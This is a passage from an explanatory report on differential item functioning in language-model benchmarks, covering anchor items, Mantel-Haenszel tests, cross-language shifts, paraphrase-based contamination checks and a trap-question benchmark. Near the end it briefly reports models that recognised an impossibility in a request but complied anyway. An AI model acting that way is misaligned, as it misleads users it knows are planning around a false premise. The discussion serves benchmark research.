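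### Testing an item for a shift

To test for differential item functioning between two groups of models, an analyst chooses *anchor items*, which are assumed to have the same difficulty for both groups. The anchors put the groups on a common scale. If the anchors look 0.5 harder for group Y than for group X, the analyst treats that as a difference in ability and subtracts it from the differences on other items. An item that looks 1.7 harder for Y is then 1.2 harder after the correction.

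The Mantel-Haenszel method instead sorts the models into bands by overall score and compares the groups within each band. If 60% of X's models and 40% of Y's models in one band get an item right, the odds of success are 1.5 and 0.67, so X's odds are 2.25 times Y's. The method then combines the ratios from all the bands. Items whose difficulty shifts between groups also distort the overall scores, so analysts often remove the flagged items, recalculate the scores and repeat the test.

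The analyst also has to allow for the number of tests. With 1,000 items and the usual 5% threshold, about 50 would look shifted by chance even if none were. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05 × 1/1,000, the second with 0.05 × 2/1,000 and so on, and flags every item up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. On average, no more than about 5% of the flagged items should be false alarms.

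Tests on models have three particular problems:

- There may be too few models. With six in each group and one answer per item, the success rates on an item have to differ by nearly 60 percentage points to reach significance, even before any correction. Comparing just two models, with 50 attempts each at every item, lowers this to about 20 points, but the result then applies only to those two models.
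- Many models are relatives. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed 1,000 models from a public leaderboard and found only 869 distinct ones, built from 50 combinations of model family and size. Fifty adapted versions of one model have the same gaps in their knowledge, but a test counts them as fifty separate pieces of evidence.
- Developers rarely disclose their corpora, so an analyst can't group models by what they were trained on.

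Release dates are a poor substitute for a disclosed training corpus. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) groups models by whether they came out before or after a benchmark. In a set of 12 models, 9 of the 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to serve as an unexposed comparison. In a set of 69, the unexposed models were few, old and weak. The estimated effect of exposure on GSM8K was +1.72 with items weighted equally and −0.78 with more weight on precise estimates.

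### Tests between model families

Paquin and Jain provide the most direct comparison between model families. Their data covers all 14,042 items in MMLU. In an appendix, they use the Mantel-Haenszel method to compare other families with Llama within ten bands of ability. The test flagged 30.2% of items as differing in difficulty between Llama and Yi, 42.9% between Llama and Mixtral, and 44.9% between Llama and Solar.

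These proportions are far above what chance would produce, so MMLU items do not have exactly the same difficulty for every family. But the many near-copies make small differences look more certain than they are. Many items can also be flagged even if the shifts in difficulty are small, and families differ in more than their training data.

In the same data, difficulties estimated from two random halves of the models had a correlation of 0.992. This shows that the estimates are precise for this population of models, but it doesn't show that they are right for each model in it. Each random half contains about the same mixture of families, so a shift between families would average out the same way in both. In the example above, any large group with equal numbers of models like A and models like B would give the item a difficulty near 1.

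### Tests between languages

Translating a question changes how much relevant text is in a model's training data but leaves the mathematics or science the same. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, on translated versions of two benchmarks. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and their sample of Global MMLU has 400 exam questions in 7 languages.

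On MGSM, Rasch difficulties estimated separately for each language correlated at 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. The quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages then served as anchors for testing the rest against English.

| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tested items with a significant shift | 48.3% | 31.8% |
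| Language with the highest share | Swahili and Telugu, 63% | Swahili, 69% |
| Average size of the shift, on the Rasch scale | 1.14 | 1.50 |

The anchors were the most stable items, so the tested ones were the least stable. If none of the anchors shifted in difficulty, about 36% of all MGSM items would have, which is still too many to assume that a translated item is as difficult as the original.

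Exposure could explain the pattern across languages, because models have probably seen much less Swahili and Telugu than German. But the anchors had already removed any disadvantage that applies to a whole language. Swahili still raised the difficulty of some problems more than others, which Dhar and colleagues attribute to the translation of individual items. A mistranslated question is more demanding, but rare words in the translation or awkward tokens could also make an item harder, and the study did not measure either.

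The shifts affected model rankings much less. Dhar and colleagues used answers in one language to pick the most informative half of the items, then compared that half's ranking of models in another language with the full benchmark's. For models not used to estimate difficulty, the median correlation between the two rankings was 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on Global MMLU. Some items shift in a model's favour and others against it, so much of the error cancels out, as it does with ten items of each kind in the 20-item example. A shortened benchmark can therefore rank models well even if its item difficulties are wrong for many of those models.

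### Exposure to the exact items

An item that some models have memorised is easier for those models than for others of equal ability, so contamination is a form of differential item functioning. To measure it without knowing what the models were trained on, Xiao and Cheng compared each model's accuracy on original benchmark items with its accuracy on paraphrases. Paraphrasing can change an item's difficulty, so they subtracted the gap they found for an uncontaminated Llama 2 model. The correction mattered on HellaSwag, where uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases.

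They checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items. The corrected gap averaged 18.7 points for models trained on the original test questions and −1.2 points for models trained only on the legitimate training questions.

Among 47 public models tested on four benchmarks, only 3 of the 188 model-benchmark pairs showed more contamination than the other models did, and one of these was Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. Model rankings on the original and paraphrased items had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

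This is good evidence that memorised test items seldom explain why one of these models ranks above another. It is much weaker evidence about frequency, because a paraphrase has the same subject as the original. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Xiao and Cheng warn that reinforcement learning in reasoning models can prevent tests of this kind from detecting contamination.

### Twelve models on the same items

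*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 1,145 questions with a hidden impossibility. In its opening example, a user who lives 50 metres from a car wash asks whether to walk or drive there to get the car washed. Models often recommend walking because the distance is short. The questions surround such traps with prices, times and distances, and a model passes if it points out the problem and declines to plan around it.

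The twelve models' failures overlapped heavily. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 45% of the questions and the weakest model failed 91%. If the models had failed independently at their own rates, all twelve would have failed together on about 16 questions, but they did so on 207. Some questions are therefore hard for all of these models, which both cognitive demand and similar training data would predict.

Wu and colleagues fitted the Rasch formula to the results and found higher average difficulties for some kinds of trap than for others. But a Rasch fit cannot reveal model-specific failures, because when every model answers every item, an item's estimated difficulty depends only on how many models pass it. Twelve models therefore give at most 13 different difficulties, and if six models pass each of two questions, both get the same difficulty even if the six models are different.

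The success rates for each kind of trap are more informative. In a missing-prerequisite trap, an object lacks a property the task needs, as when someone tries to carry water in a slotted spoon. In a rule-mismatch trap, something resembles what an institution requires but isn't valid, as when someone offers a photograph of banknotes as payment.

| Model | All traps | Missing prerequisite | Rule mismatch |
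|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 30.3% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 27.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 52.8% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2% | 36.9% | 45.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 have almost the same overall score, but GPT-5.5 scores nearly 26 points higher on missing prerequisites, and Claude Opus 4.6 scores about 5 points higher on rule mismatches. If each question had the same difficulty for every model, two models with such similar overall scores should do about equally well on each kind of trap. Missing prerequisites are the hardest of the benchmark's four kinds of trap for both Claude models and the easiest for GPT-5.5.

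Failures also overlap more between related models. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-R1 failed the same 38.3% of the questions, compared with the 34.4% expected if their failures were independent. This is a correlation of about 0.18. For two versions of DeepSeek-V4, the correlation is about 0.40.

How natural a question sounds was almost uncorrelated with its fitted difficulty (r = −0.059). If odd, rare phrasing made questions hard, less natural questions should have been harder. But a language model rated the naturalness, and Wu and colleagues kept only questions that scored at least 3.5 out of 5, a narrow range that would weaken any correlation. Naturalness also describes a question's wording, not how often people write about the situation in it.

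How Wu and colleagues built the benchmark could have caused some of the shifts. They drew solvers from a pool of four of the twelve models they later tested, and kept a question only if a solver failed it. This selects questions that are hard for those four models in particular. Claude Opus 4.7 also rewrote the questions while the benchmark was being built. Selection can't easily explain GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 on missing prerequisites, though, because GPT-5.5 was in the pool and Claude Opus 4.6 was not.

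### Human difficulty and longer reasoning

People provide another comparison because they have been exposed to different material from any model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, a contest for school students. The contest results show how hard each problem is for people. They ran OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with low, medium and high reasoning budgets. At each budget, they trained a probe on the model's internal state before it wrote anything, to predict how often it would solve each problem.

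As the reasoning budget rose, the correlation between the predicted difficulty for the model and difficulty for people fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. The pretraining corpus was the same at all three budgets, so exposure in pretraining can't by itself explain the change. Lugoloobi and colleagues argue that the correlation fell because longer reasoning lets the model solve problems that people find hard.

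The fall in the correlation with human difficulty may be smaller than it looks, because it concerns the probe's predictions and not the model's actual success. The correlation between those predictions and actual success also fell by about 31%, from 0.58 to 0.40, the same percentage drop as in the correlation with human difficulty. Five attempts per problem give only a rough measure of success, and if the model solved most problems every time, there was little variation left to predict. The study varied the budget of only one model.

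Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer chains of thought for problems that people find hard, even when it solved them reliably. The cognitive demand that makes a problem hard for people therefore still affected how much the model wrote.

Item difficulties estimated from models' responses also change whenever stronger models are added to the population, which is one reason Romero and colleagues propose calibrating demand ratings against people instead.

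### Other causes of a shift

An item can be harder for one model than for another of equal ability because of differences in pretraining exposure, but also because of differences in their tokenizers. For example, GPT-3.5 made errors on sums written without commas because of its tokenizer.

Later training probably matters more for current models. Paquin and Jain estimated each model's ability on science and mathematics questions separately from its ability on the rest of MMLU. Most models did about equally well on both, but Qwen2-72B was 0.88 standard deviations better at science and mathematics. Paquin and Jain say such gaps occur in models tuned for reasoning.

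The trap questions also suggest that later training contributes to difficulty. In some responses, a model identified the impossibility but complied with the request anyway. Wu and colleagues took these cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the task. All four models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. Since they could usually supply the fact, these failures are more likely to come from a learned tendency to comply than from gaps in the corpus. The result doesn't cover responses in which the model missed the trap.

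Architecture is the hardest cause to isolate because each developer changes it along with everything else. The model families in Paquin and Jain's test differ in architecture, corpus, tokenizer and later training, so the test can't show which of these changed an item's difficulty.

A test of exposure would need two groups of models with the same design and tokenizer, trained on different public corpora. For each item, the analyst would compare the corrected shift with the difference in the item's log frequency between the two corpora. Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest that a fact with 100 relevant documents in one corpus and 1,000 in the other should be about 10 points easier for the second group. If the shifts followed the differences in frequency, exposure would explain them; otherwise, something else would be the cause. The models that Kim and colleagues trained on different web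 collections would suit this test if someone compared them item by item.
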